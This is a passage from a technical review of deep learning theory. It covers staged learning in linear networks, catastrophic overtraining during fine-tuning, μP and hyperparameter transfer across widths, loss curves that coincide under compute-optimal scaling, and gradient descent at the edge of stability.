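| Equal singular values | No plateaus after the first | Shorter plateaus, but still present |
| Larger random initial weights | Shorter plateaus | Shorter plateaus |

They also predicted a loss curve that they believe nobody had observed before. If a linear network starts with large, low-rank weights, the loss should first drop exponentially and then show plateaus, and it did. An exponential drop at the start is therefore not a reliable sign of lazy training.

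The theory also predicts that some networks should not learn in stages. Networks with large random initial weights start training too far from the connecting paths. Networks with the tanh rule start out almost linear and develop weights of rank one, but those weights no longer make the network behave like a narrower one, so it need not approach the next saddle. This supports Saxe and colleagues' warning about their tanh experiment.

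Most of the analysis of training applies to two-layer networks. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) studied deep networks that replace negative values with zero (ReLU networks), and how training leaves the first saddle, where all weights are zero. Along the best escape direction, the largest singular value of the weights in layer $\ell$ is at least $\ell^{1/4}$ times any other. That guarantees only a factor of 2 at layer 16, so the preference for low rank may be mild. A proof that covers all of training in deeper networks is an open problem, according to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025).

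### Order of learning and test error

A deep linear network can only represent linear functions, so it fits images and text badly. The exact solution also requires whitened inputs and specially chosen initial weights. Simulations show that small random weights are often close enough, and Kunin and colleagues' conjecture relaxes the condition on the inputs. But tests of these theories mostly compare training curves on synthetic tasks. The order of learning is much easier to predict than the test error on natural data, which also depends on noise, the amount of data and what the network does with weak modes.

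Goldt and colleagues analysed a student network with $L$ more hidden units than its teacher, trained on labels with noise of variance $\sigma^2$. They found that at a small learning rate $\eta$, the final test error is proportional to $\eta\sigma^2L$. The error grows with $L$ because the surplus units should have zero weights, but the noise keeps their weights fluctuating. Practical networks usually improve with size, and this result holds only for a fixed learning rate and fixed output weights. It does show that learning in stages does not by itself make a large network generalise well.

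### Catastrophic overtraining

A language model with better pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, is not always better after fine-tuning, although developers usually assume it will be. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a counterexample and used deep linear networks to explain it in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They took saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions, using the learning rate that worked best for it.

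Before fine-tuning, more pretraining always helped. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human preferences, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on instruction following than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It also scored about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions, and its overall performance fell to the level of a version pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining.

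The name overstates the measured effect, which did not appear in every test. When OLMo-1B was fine-tuned to answer questions about images, its score on that task did not fall, though some of its other abilities did. Models with 7 billion parameters showed no overtraining up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, whereas the smaller model began to decline at about 2,500. If this ratio sets the threshold, which the experiments do not establish, a 7-billion-parameter model would reach it at about 17 trillion tokens.

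The saved versions came from a single run whose learning rate fell over time, so the later ones differed in learning rate as well as in number of tokens. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and reduced the learning rate to zero in every run. When they then added random noise to the weights, the same amount did more damage to models with longer pretraining, and eventually the extra damage outweighed the benefit of the extra text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. When they chose the best learning rate for each model, longer pretraining still reduced performance on some tasks but not on others.

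Their explanation uses a two-layer linear network that learns modes one at a time. Let the network have $d$ inputs and outputs, and add noise of variance $\gamma^2$ to every weight after pretraining. Each layer multiplies the noise in the other, so every learned mode adds a route by which noise reaches the output. Measured as total squared error, learning a mode of strength $s$ removes an error of $s^2$ but adds one of $2d\gamma^2s$. The mode does more harm than good if

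$$s < 2d\gamma^2$$

With $d = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the threshold is 2. Learning the mode with $s = 4$ removes an error of 16 and adds 8, whereas learning the mode with $s = 1$ removes 1 and adds 2. Each mode the network learns makes it more sensitive to noise. But it learns strong modes first, and these remove more error than they add, so the total error after adding noise falls early in pretraining and rises later.

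Fine-tuning works similarly if the new task has the same modes with different strengths. A mode that pretraining has not reached stays at zero, while a learned mode moves to its new strength $s'$. The learned mode then contributes an error of $(s'-s)^2$ on the original task, compared with $s^2$ if pretraining had not reached it. Learning the mode therefore increases the final error if $s' > 2s$. With $s = 1$ and $s' = 3$, for example, the error is 4 instead of 1. Springer and colleagues prove that overtraining is inevitable in this model if the new task makes all the later modes sufficiently stronger. They also prove that penalizing movement away from the pretrained weights delays overtraining, but makes the model learn the new task less well.

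The condition on the new task is strict. If fine-tuning only erased a weak mode, it would cancel the benefit of having learned that mode, but it would not make the longer-trained model worse than the one trained for less time. The experiments do not show that instruction data strengthen the weak modes of ordinary text by a factor of more than two. The noise argument does not need this condition and is more convincing.

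Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, also found that later versions of a model forget more, mostly in models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, but they propose a different cause. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which lets the weights settle where the loss is more sharply curved. Fine-tuning then does more damage. To second order, moving the weights by $\Delta$ from a point where the gradient is small raises the pretraining loss by

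$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top}H\Delta$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's curvatures.

The clearest evidence comes from SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining. Its estimated sharpness stayed flat during that period. When the learning rate fell, both this estimate and forgetting after fine-tuning rose sharply. The linear argument cannot predict this jump because it doesn't include a learning rate in pretraining. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. The fall in learning rate also doesn't fully explain why Springer and colleagues' small models became more fragile with longer training, since they all ended at a learning rate of zero. But longer schedules in those runs also included more steps at low learning rates, so the effects of training length and low learning rates cannot be fully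 separated.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), a group that includes three of the original researchers, found the growing fragility again in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*. They pretrained models of 20 to 150 million parameters on up to 192 billion tokens and compared the standard optimiser with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights where the loss stays low even after a small harmful change. In a 60-million-parameter model fine-tuned on computer code, this method reduced the rise in pretraining loss from 0.5 to 0.1 for the same performance on code. It also reduced forgetting between models with equal pretraining loss, so the damage does not depend only on how much a model has learned.

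Lowering the learning rate over the last 5% of training gave the best trade-off between learning and forgetting, although lowering it over the last 20% gave the best model before fine-tuning. Watts and colleagues then used the sharpness-aware method to train OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, on 50 billion more. This model forgot 31% less after fine-tuning on mathematics than one trained with the standard method, and degraded 40% less when they compressed its weights to 4 bits.

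## Infinitely wide networks that learn features

Infinitely wide networks can compute nonlinear functions of the data and also change their features during training if we scale their output differently than in the lazy limit. Deep linear networks and lazy networks can't do both. The infinite-width limit with this new scaling rarely gives a formula for the test error, but engineers can use it to decide how to adjust the learning rate as a model grows. Researchers have tested this method on models with billions of parameters.

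### How far each weight must move

Consider a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units and an output scale $c$:

$$f(x) = c\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x)$$

The weights start with a typical size of 1. Suppose training has to change the output by about 1, and moves every output weight $a_j$ by a distance $\delta$ in the useful direction. Each unit then contributes about $c\delta$ and all of them together $cm\delta$, so

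$$\delta \approx \frac{1}{cm}$$

The lazy regime has $c = 1/\sqrt{m}$, which gives a small shift of $1/\sqrt{m}$. If $c = 1/m$, then $\delta \approx 1$ at every width, and each weight must move about as far as its own initial size. The same estimate applies to the weights $w_j$, which determine what a hidden unit responds to, so the features change however wide the network is.

With $c = 1/m$ the network's output also starts close to zero. The initial output is a sum of $m$ terms with random signs, so its size is about $\sqrt{m}$ before scaling and $1/\sqrt{m}$ after. The gradients are smaller too, and theorists multiply the learning rate by $m$ to compensate.

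We can solve a linear example exactly. Let the network be $f(x) = c\sum_j a_jw_jx$, let the target be $x$ itself, and draw all the initial weights independently from a normal distribution with variance 1. Gradient flow multiplies every sum $a_j+w_j$ by a common factor and divides every difference $a_j-w_j$ by the same factor. In a wide network that starts at zero output, the NTK then grows during training by a factor of

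$$\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{(cm)^2}}$$

With $c = 1/m$ this is $\sqrt{2}$, a 41% rise at any width. With $c = 1/\sqrt{m}$ it is $\sqrt{1+1/m}$, a 0.005% rise for 10,000 units.

Width is not essential to either behaviour. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) shows that almost any model becomes lazy if its output starts near zero and we multiply that output by a large enough constant, because the weights then need to move less. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the weights grew and gathered around the three directions that the smaller network used. With a multiplier of 30, the loss also fell, but the weights hardly moved.

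### A distribution of neurons

When $c = 1/m$, the output is an average over hidden units. Their order does not matter, so we can describe the whole network by the fraction of units that have each setting of the weights. Call this distribution $\rho$, and write $\theta = (a,w)$ for the weights of one unit. The output becomes

$$f(x;\rho) = \int a\,\sigma(w\cdot x)\,d\rho(\theta)$$

Under gradient flow, each unit moves downhill on a surface $\Psi$:

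$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla_\theta\Psi(\theta;\rho), \qquad \Psi(\theta;\rho) = -\mathbb{E}_x\big[(f^*(x)-f(x;\rho))\,a\,\sigma(w\cdot x)\big]$$

where $f^*$ is the target. The surface is low where a unit's output agrees with the error that remains, so $-\Psi$ is the same quantity as the utility in Kunin and colleagues' alternating gradient flows. As the units move, the error changes, and so does the surface. The distribution obeys

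$$\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial t} = \nabla_\theta\cdot\big(\rho\,\nabla_\theta\Psi(\theta;\rho)\big)$$

This is a continuity equation, the kind that describes a fluid whose total mass stays constant. The other units affect each unit only through their combined output, which physicists call a mean field. *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, 2018) proves that stochastic gradient descent follows this equation in a suitable limit of many units and small steps. It also uses the equation to show that training reaches a nearly ideal test error in several specific examples.

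The same equation also describes the lazy regime. *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks* (2019) multiplies the output by a constant $\alpha$ and divides the speed of every unit by $\alpha$. The output then changes as fast as before, but the units travel only about $1/\alpha$ as far. As $\alpha$ grows, the distribution stops moving and training reduces to learning with a fixed kernel.

### Scaling rules for deep networks

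In a deep network, each layer needs its own scaling. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Tensor Programs V*, using the network $f(x) = (V\cdot U)\,x$, where $x$ is a single number and $U$ and $V$ each contain $n$ weights. In the standard parameterisation, the default in common software, the entries of $U$ start with variance 1 and those of $V$ with variance $1/n$. One gradient step with learning rate 1 adds $\theta U$ to $V$ and $\theta V$ to $U$, where $\theta$ is a number that does not grow with $n$. The new output contains the term $\theta\,(U\cdot U)\,x$, and $U\cdot U$ is about $n$. At a width of $n = 10{,}000$, a single step therefore changes the output by roughly 10,000 times as much as it should.

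Dividing the learning rate by $n$ prevents this, but then the change in $U$ contributes only about $\theta/n$, and the first layer hardly learns. No single rate suits both layers, so the solution is to start $V$ with variance $1/n^2$ and use a learning rate of $1/n$ for $V$ and $n$ for $U$. Both layers then change the output by an amount that does not depend on width.

Yang and Hu had worked out such rules for networks of any depth in 2021 and called them the maximal update parameterisation, or μP. The exponents depend on the optimiser. Adam, the usual choice for language models, rescales gradients so that every weight moves by about the learning rate at each step. A hidden unit sums $n$ inputs. If the weight changes all line up with those inputs, the unit's value shifts by $n$ times the learning rate, so the rate must fall as $1/n$. The embedding layer looks up one list of numbers for each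 token without summing, so its rate can stay constant.

In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) compare μP with the standard parameterisation for a transformer trained with Adam. Here $n$ is the width and $d$ is the size of an attention head. Layer normalisation rescales the signals inside the network.

| Setting | Standard | μP |
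|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, embedding | $1/n$ | constant |
| Learning rate, layer normalisation | $1/n$ | constant |
| Learning rate, hidden and output layers | $1/n$ | $1/n$ |
| Variance of initial output weights | $1/n$ | $1/n^2$ |
| Divisor of attention scores | $\sqrt{d}$ | $d$ |

Under μP, training approaches a definite limit as the width grows, and every layer learns in that limit. The theory's main prediction is that a plot of final loss against learning rate should therefore approach a fixed curve, so the best learning rate should stop changing as the network gets wider. Engineers can find the best learning rate on a narrow model, which takes less compute to train, and use it for a wide one. This method is called hyperparameter transfer.

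Yang and colleagues found the predicted difference in a small network trained on CIFAR-10. As the width increased from 256 to 8,192, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten in the standard parameterisation but stayed the same in μP.

Their larger tests made the method popular. They tuned a model of 13 million parameters and copied the settings to BERT-large, a language model with 350 million. The resulting model beat a well-tuned baseline, with a test loss of 1.683 against 1.731. The search took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. They also tuned a model of 40 million parameters and copied the settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. This search took 7% of the compute used to train the large model. The resulting model did better than the published 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most of the reported tests and about as well as the version with 13 billion.

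The GPT-3 comparison had two confounds. The researchers retrained the original model as a baseline but mistakenly gave it a different kind of attention. They also trained their own model at higher numerical precision because it kept diverging at the original precision. These differences may partly explain the gap in validation loss, 1.98 against 2.03. They do not affect the finding that a 6.7-billion-parameter model can be tuned using one 168 times smaller.

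*Depthwise Hyperparameter Transfer in Residual Networks* (2023) reports that the best learning rate under μP does not always carry over to deeper networks, but that it does in residual networks if each of the $L$ blocks contributes in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$. Simon and colleagues describe a second limit in which each block contributes in proportion to $1/L$. The two limits lead to different solutions in transformers, and it is not yet clear which matters more.

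### Agreement between networks of different widths

If practical networks are close to this limit, networks of different widths should behave alike. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues, 2023) tested this for image classifiers and transformers trained with μP, comparing losses, predictions on individual test examples, internal features and sharpness.

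The width a network needed to match much wider ones depended on the task. On CIFAR-5m, a width of 128 was enough through a full pass over five million images. ImageNet needed a width of about 512 for four passes, and WikiText-103 needed about 4,000 for one pass. These are ordinary widths, since the largest GPT-3 model has a width of 12,288.

On the harder tasks, networks of all widths started on the same loss curve, but then the narrow ones fell behind, the narrowest first. Random variation from the initial weights causes part of this gap. That part shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ and disappears when we average the outputs of many networks. The larger part remained after averaging, so an ensemble of narrow networks still did worse than one wide network. The infinite-width limit therefore describes early training best, and it stays accurate for longer as networks get wider.

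Repeating data also weakened the agreement. When Vyas and colleagues trained networks for many passes over the same 200,000 images, the training losses of different widths did not converge, even at the largest widths they tried.

### Why a narrow model is a useful guide

These results make the success of transfer puzzling. If the narrow model had already reached the limit, there would be no reason to train the wide one. The narrow model's best learning rate must therefore be close to its infinite-width value while its loss is still far from the limit.

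In *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer*, Noci, Meterez and colleagues (2024) proposed sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss, as a possible explanation for this. In a bowl-shaped loss of curvature $\lambda$, gradient descent diverges if the learning rate exceeds $2/\lambda$, so sharpness limits how fast a network can train. Under μP, sharpness followed nearly the same course at every width, but the loss did not. The gap in loss from a network of width 4,096 grew as training time to a power above 0.6, and the gap in the largest eigenvalue of the NTK grew roughly as the square of training time. In the lazy parameterisation, sharpness fell as width increased, and the best learning rate did not transfer. The evidence is a correlation across parameterisations, though it extends to transformers and to networks trained on ImageNet.

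Transfer also has to save computation, and Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, worked out when it does. Suppose that at width $n$ the loss is about $n^{-\alpha}$ from its limit, and the best learning rate is about $n^{-\beta}$ from its own. The loss is roughly a parabola near its lowest point, so copying a slightly wrong rate costs about the square of the error, $n^{-2\beta}$. For a given budget, transfer beats direct tuning if this cost shrinks faster than the loss gap, which requires

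$$\beta > \frac{\alpha}{2}$$

μP does not guarantee this. Ghosh and colleagues trained a two-layer network under μP on a target that depends on only a few directions of its inputs. The best learning rate jumped at a width of 8,192, so anyone who had tuned it on narrower networks would have chosen badly.

They suggest that transfer works in practice because a few directions in each weight matrix account for most of the fall in loss. In transformers trained with Adam, progress along these directions was almost the same at every width and largely determined the best learning rate. The remaining directions accounted for wider models' advantage and mattered most for difficult examples. With the Muon optimiser, progress was spread over many more directions, so transfer may be less reliable.

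*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) covers a simple case, deep linear networks trained by gradient descent with the first and last layers fixed. It proves that under μP, the best learning rate after any given number of steps tends to a constant above zero as width grows. After one step the constant has a formula. With $L$ trained layers and a single example of standard length, it is $1/L$, and the best rate at width $n$ differs from it by at most about $1/\sqrt{n}$. In the standard parameterisation the best rate instead tends to zero, and in the lazy parameterisation it grows without limit. The theorem does not show that the best rate under μP converges fast enough for transfer to be useful.

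### Learning rates by layer and weight decay

Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, trained tens of thousands of language models, with up to 26.8 billion parameters, using four parameterisations and three optimisers. All four parameterisations allowed transfer across widths once each type of layer had its own learning rate, although Yang and colleagues had argued that only μP should. The best combination for Adam was the standard parameterisation with a constant learning rate for the embedding and a rate of $1/n$ elsewhere, and it outperformed μP.

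Kalra and Barkeshli tested all 16 combinations of the four settings in the table above, where μP differs from their version of the standard parameterisation, and found that nearly all of μP's benefit came from the embedding's learning rate. In the standard parameterisation, the embedding layer learned too slowly and held back the rest of the network. Raising its learning rate removed the instabilities and made transfer about as good as under μP, while lowering it in μP brought the instabilities back.

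Yang and colleagues had predicted this failure from the theory, warning that a single learning rate small enough for the other layers would leave the embeddings of wide models almost untrained. Everett and colleagues note that small experiments can miss mismatched rates, which may cause trouble only in models above a certain size.

A more serious challenge concerns the rule that the hidden layers' learning rate should fall as $1/n$. The rule assumes that weight updates line up with a layer's inputs better than the weights do, by a factor that grows as $\sqrt{n}$. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) measured this factor in LLaMA-style transformers. The factor matched the assumption only briefly, falling to about 1 early in training in both narrow and wide models. From then on, the updates should have been the same fraction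 of the weights at every width.

They argue that weight decay is what keeps that fraction the same. At each step it shrinks the weights by a fraction $\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the decay strength. Eventually the shrinking balances the growth from the updates, and the relative size of an update settles at a value proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$. In a model 16 times as wide, μP divides $\eta$ by 16, so the relative updates fall to a quarter of their size if $\lambda$ stays the same, but do not change if $\lambda$ rises 16-fold. Of the two options, only raising $\lambda$ gave good transfer in models with about a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens.

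Weight decay therefore cancelled μP's prescribed scaling for most of training. μP's only remaining effect was to make updates smaller at the start, much like a warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually. Kosson and colleagues could largely replace μP with a stronger warmup.

The two explanations are compatible. In both of their parameterisations, Kalra and Barkeshli raised the decay strength as the learning rate fell, so their comparison already included the correction that Kosson and colleagues recommend. Together, the experiments support both transfer as a method and the use of separate learning rates for different layers. They give much less support to the original derivation, which takes the width to infinity while the number of training steps and the dataset stay fixed, whereas developers usually increase all three together.

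### Loss curves that coincide

When model size and training time grow together, a different regularity appears. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters to predict images and chess games token by token. Each model trained for the number of tokens $t^*$ that makes best use of its compute. They subtracted the estimated floor $L_0$ from each loss curve and divided by the final value:

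$$\ell(x) = \frac{L(xt^*)-L_0}{L(t^*)-L_0}$$

where $x$ is the fraction of training completed. The curves for different sizes coincided. When the learning rate fell to zero at the end, they differed over much of training by less than the loss of a single model varies between random seeds.

The match follows from power laws if the learning rate is constant. Suppose that a model with $p$ parameters has the loss $L = L_0 + t^{-\mu} + p^{-\nu}$ after $t$ tokens. The best use of compute requires $\mu t^{-\mu} = \nu p^{-\nu}$, so the two terms keep a fixed ratio $r = \nu/\mu$ at the end of training. Substituting this gives

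$$\ell(x) = \frac{r\,x^{-\mu}+1}{r+1}$$

and $p$ has dropped out. With $\mu = \nu = 0.5$, for example, every model has 1.5 times its final reducible loss after a quarter of its training. Qiu and colleagues use a separate model of gradient noise to explain why the curves also coincide when the learning rate changes.

The curves separate if the settings scale badly. In a fully connected network, they separated when one learning rate was used at all widths instead of μP, even among small models whose final losses were almost identical. In the chess models, they separated when the number of tokens grew as $p^{1.2}$ instead of the estimated optimum, $p^{1.02}$. Engineers can therefore use the match to check their settings with little compute before a large run. But the derivation assumes the power laws, so it does not explain scaling laws.

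Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, turned the regularity into a forecasting tool in November 2026. Their formula for the loss after a fraction $x$ of training with total compute $C$ is

$$L(x) = \big(1-\Phi(x)\big)L_{\text{off}} + \Phi(x)\big(L_* + \alpha C^{\beta}\big)$$

The last bracket is an ordinary scaling law for the final loss, with a floor $L_*$ and a negative exponent $\beta$. The shared curve $\Phi$ describes how the loss approaches this final value, and equals 1 at the end of training. Using the formula requires fitting this curve and five numbers, one of which sets how much of the start of training to ignore. Convex optimisation theory, which deals with bowl-shaped losses, suggests the form of $\Phi$ but not its coefficients.

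The formula, fitted to models with 1.18 to 4.16 billion parameters, predicted the whole loss curve of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5%. Bu and colleagues also applied it to Microsoft's released training records for MAI-Base-2, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion are active per token. They fitted the curve to much smaller models and three early checkpoints of the large one, and used Microsoft's law for the final loss. The prediction was off by 0.34% on average and 0.68% at most over a 130-fold increase in compute.

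Stating the error as a percentage of the total loss makes such forecasts look more accurate than they are, because most of that loss is a floor that training can't reduce. If we count compute as six operations per active parameter per token, Microsoft's law gives a final loss of about 0.80, with only 0.11 of it above the floor. An error of 0.3% in the total is then about 2% of the reducible part, which is still very accurate.

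The formula has other limits. It applies only when the ratio of tokens to parameters and the shape of the learning-rate schedule stay fixed. At 20 tokens per parameter, Bu and colleagues recommend models with at least 2 billion parameters. On models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, the largest errors were between 3.5% and 6.9%, depending on the test text. The formula cannot predict the constants for a new family of models, so it describes a family only after someone has trained its smaller members.

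### Finite networks as approximations

Many theorists assume that a practical network is a noisy, finite approximation to an infinite one. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and compare it to solving a fluid equation on a computer, where dividing space into a finer grid takes more computation but gives a result closer to the true solution. A network's width and depth would correspond to the fineness of the grid. If the hypothesis is right, finite size typically makes performance worse and is worth accepting only because it saves data, memory and compute.

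Good evidence supports this hypothesis for width. Yang and colleagues trained four-layer models under μP on GPT-3's data, with widths from 256 to 32,768, and the wider models did at least as well as narrower ones at almost every point in training. The earlier finding that very wide image networks can do worse than moderately wide ones does not count against the hypothesis, because those networks used the lazy scaling, in which extra width suppresses feature learning.

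According to Simon and colleagues, the hypothesis would be false if finite size had a general benefit that nothing else could provide. This would be hard to show. For example, if a narrow network generalised better on repeated data, a defender could reply that weight decay or earlier stopping would help a wide one just as much. A useful test would have to specify in advance which substitutes are allowed.

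If the hypothesis is right, we can improve on the limit by adding corrections for finite width. Roberts, Yaida and Hanin wrote the best-known book on this approach. The idea is to write a quantity $Q$ at width $n$ as a series,

$$Q(n) = Q_\infty + \frac{Q_1}{n} + \frac{Q_2}{n^2} + \cdots$$

and keep the first term or two after the limit. In the lazy parameterisation, both the variation between random starts and the change in the kernel during training appear at order $1/n$. The linear example above shows the second effect, since the kernel grew by a factor of $\sqrt{1+1/m}$, or about $1+1/(2m)$. Some feature learning therefore returns as a small correction to a theory that has none at infinite width.

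A short series works only while the corrections are small. Vyas, Noci and their colleagues measured the corrections and found that they grow with training time. In networks without residual connections, they also grow with the ratio of depth to width. Starting from the feature-learning limit avoids treating a large change in the features as a small correction, but its equations are harder to solve.

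Because of that difficulty, the feature-learning limit has produced fewer numerical predictions than the lazy one. In the lazy limit, we can compute the kernel before training and use it to calculate the test error. In the feature-learning limit, the kernel changes along with the distribution of neurons, and nobody has a closed-form solution for natural data. Theorists can solve or simplify the equations for artificial targets, such as functions of a few directions in Gaussian data. For real tasks, Vyas and Noci and their colleagues used the widest network they could train as a stand-in for the infinite one. The limit also doesn't provide scaling exponents, because an infinitely wide network can fit any fixed dataset perfectly, which leaves no dependence on model size to explain.

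The theory also doesn't explain what the learned features mean. Theorists disagree about how to define feature learning, but at minimum they require that a network's internal response to a given input change during training. An equation for the distribution of neurons can describe how far the weights move and where they gather, but not whether a group of neurons has come to detect edges, grammatical number or something no human would name.

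## Gradient descent at the edge of stability

The edge of stability is a training regime in which the sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss, stays close to the highest value at which gradient descent is stable. Most of the models so far rely on gradient flow, which is stable at any curvature, so they leave this regime out. The regime matters in practice because gradient descent usually enters it at the learning rates engineers use.

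### When a step is too large

Suppose that the loss in one direction is $\frac{1}{2}Sx^2$, where $x$ is the distance from the minimum and $S$ is the curvature. Under gradient flow, $x$ shrinks as $e^{-St}$ for any positive $S$. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives instead

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\eta S)\,x_t$$

The weight moves away from the minimum if $1-\eta S$ is below $-1$, which happens when the curvature $S$ exceeds $2/\eta$. With $\eta = 0.02$, the threshold is 100. At a curvature of 90, each step multiplies the error by $-0.8$, so the weight jumps from side to side but still approaches the minimum. At 110, the factor is $-1.2$, so the error changes sign and grows by 20% at every step, and after 25 steps it is 95 times as large.

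On a quadratic loss with many weights, the same rule applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so training diverges if the curvature along any one of them exceeds $2/\eta$. Under classical theory, the learning rate should therefore stay below $2/S$, where $S$ is the sharpness.

### Sharpness in trained networks

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured the sharpness while training networks by full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole dataset at each step. Their main example was a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 200 units, trained on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. At a learning rate of 2/600, the sharpness rose through most of training without reaching the threshold of 600. They call this rise progressive sharpening.

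At a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness reached the threshold of 200. The weights then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction, as the quadratic rule predicts, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. But training did not diverge. The sharpness hovered at or just above 200, and the loss kept falling over long periods, though it often rose over short ones. In another run, the learning rate dropped from 2/200 to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately began to climb again and stopped at the new threshold of 300.

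The pattern recurred in eleven fully connected and convolutional designs, with both squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. It also appeared in a transformer trained on WikiText-2, in deep linear networks, and in three standard image networks trained on all of CIFAR-10. For one of these, a VGG network, the sharpness along the gradient flow path rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Training at a learning rate low enough to stay stable throughout would have taken at least 16,622 steps. Training took 329 steps at a rate of 0.16, which puts the stability threshold at 12.5.

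Lazy networks do not behave this way, because their curvature barely changes during training. Consistent with this, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found less progressive sharpening in wider networks.

### How oscillation lowers the sharpness

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained why training survives. Take a point $\theta^*$ where the sharpness has just reached $2/\eta$. Let $u$ be the sharpest direction and $x$ the displacement along it. The quadratic picture treats the curvature as constant, but expanding the gradient one order further gives

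$$\nabla L(\theta^*+xu) \approx \nabla L(\theta^*) + xS\,u + \tfrac{1}{2}x^2\,\nabla S$$

The term $xSu$ produces the oscillation. It changes sign at every step, so its effects nearly cancel over two steps. The last term comes from the third derivative of the loss, which measures how the curvature changes with the weights. It points in the direction that increases the sharpness fastest. It does not cancel, because $x^2$ is positive on both sides of the valley. Since gradient descent subtracts the gradient, every step of the oscillation also pushes the weights towards lower sharpness. First-order estimates of an update omit these effects, so they lose accuracy at large learning rates.

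Now let $y$ be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$. Let $\alpha = -\nabla L\cdot\nabla S$, which measures how strongly ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and $\beta = \|\nabla S\|^2$. The motion then follows two equations:

$$x_{t+1} \approx -(1+\eta y_t)\,x_t, \qquad y_{t+1} \approx y_t + \eta\left(\alpha - \tfrac{1}{2}\beta x_t^2\right)$$

This example uses $\eta = 0.02$, $\alpha = 50$, $\beta = 10{,}000$ and an initial displacement of 0.01. The oscillation adds about $x^2/\eta$ to the loss.

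| Step | Size of oscillation | Sharpness | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 100.0 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 109.8 | 0.03 |
| 17 | 0.11 | 115.0 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.23 | 111.4 | 2.76 |
| 22 | 0.33 | 99.6 | 5.38 |
| 24 | 0.26 | 80.2 | 3.35 |
| 26 | 0.08 | 73.1 | 0.29 |

At first the oscillation is too small to affect the sharpness, which rises by about 1 per step. Once the sharpness passes 100, the oscillation grows faster and faster. When the oscillation exceeds $\sqrt{2\alpha/\beta} = 0.1$, the third-derivative term outweighs the upward push and the sharpness starts to fall. The oscillation keeps growing until the sharpness is back below 100, then dies away, and the sharpness slowly starts to rise again.

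In the long run, gradient descent therefore behaves much like a method that minimises the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below $2/\eta$. Damian and colleagues proved that the paths of the two methods stay close for a limited number of steps, under conditions they checked numerically. The full version of their equations tracked the loss, the sharpness and the distance from the constrained path in a three-layer fully connected network, a three-layer convolutional network and a two-layer transformer. After a few cycles, the oscillation in these networks settled at the predicted size.

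The analysis covers only one unstable direction, and it assumes progressive sharpening by taking $\alpha$ to be positive. The edge of stability was already known, so the analysis explains it after the fact, but the equations also give the size and timing of individual oscillations.

### The central flow

Usually several directions reach the threshold, and their oscillations interact, often chaotically. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoid this difficulty by following only the time-averaged path. For one unstable direction, the average of $x$ is zero but the average of $x^2$ is some positive number $\sigma^2$. Averaging the expansion above gives

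$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\nabla S\right]$$

This is gradient flow with a penalty on sharpness. To find $\sigma^2$, they use the observation that the sharpness stays at $2/\eta$ on average. Only one value keeps it there:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{2\alpha}{\beta}$$

In the example, $\sigma^2$ is 0.01, so a typical displacement is 0.1. With several unstable directions, a covariance matrix replaces $\sigma^2$, and the requirement that no curvature rise above $2/\eta$ again helps determine the matrix. If every curvature is below $2/\eta$, the penalty is zero and the central flow is ordinary gradient flow.

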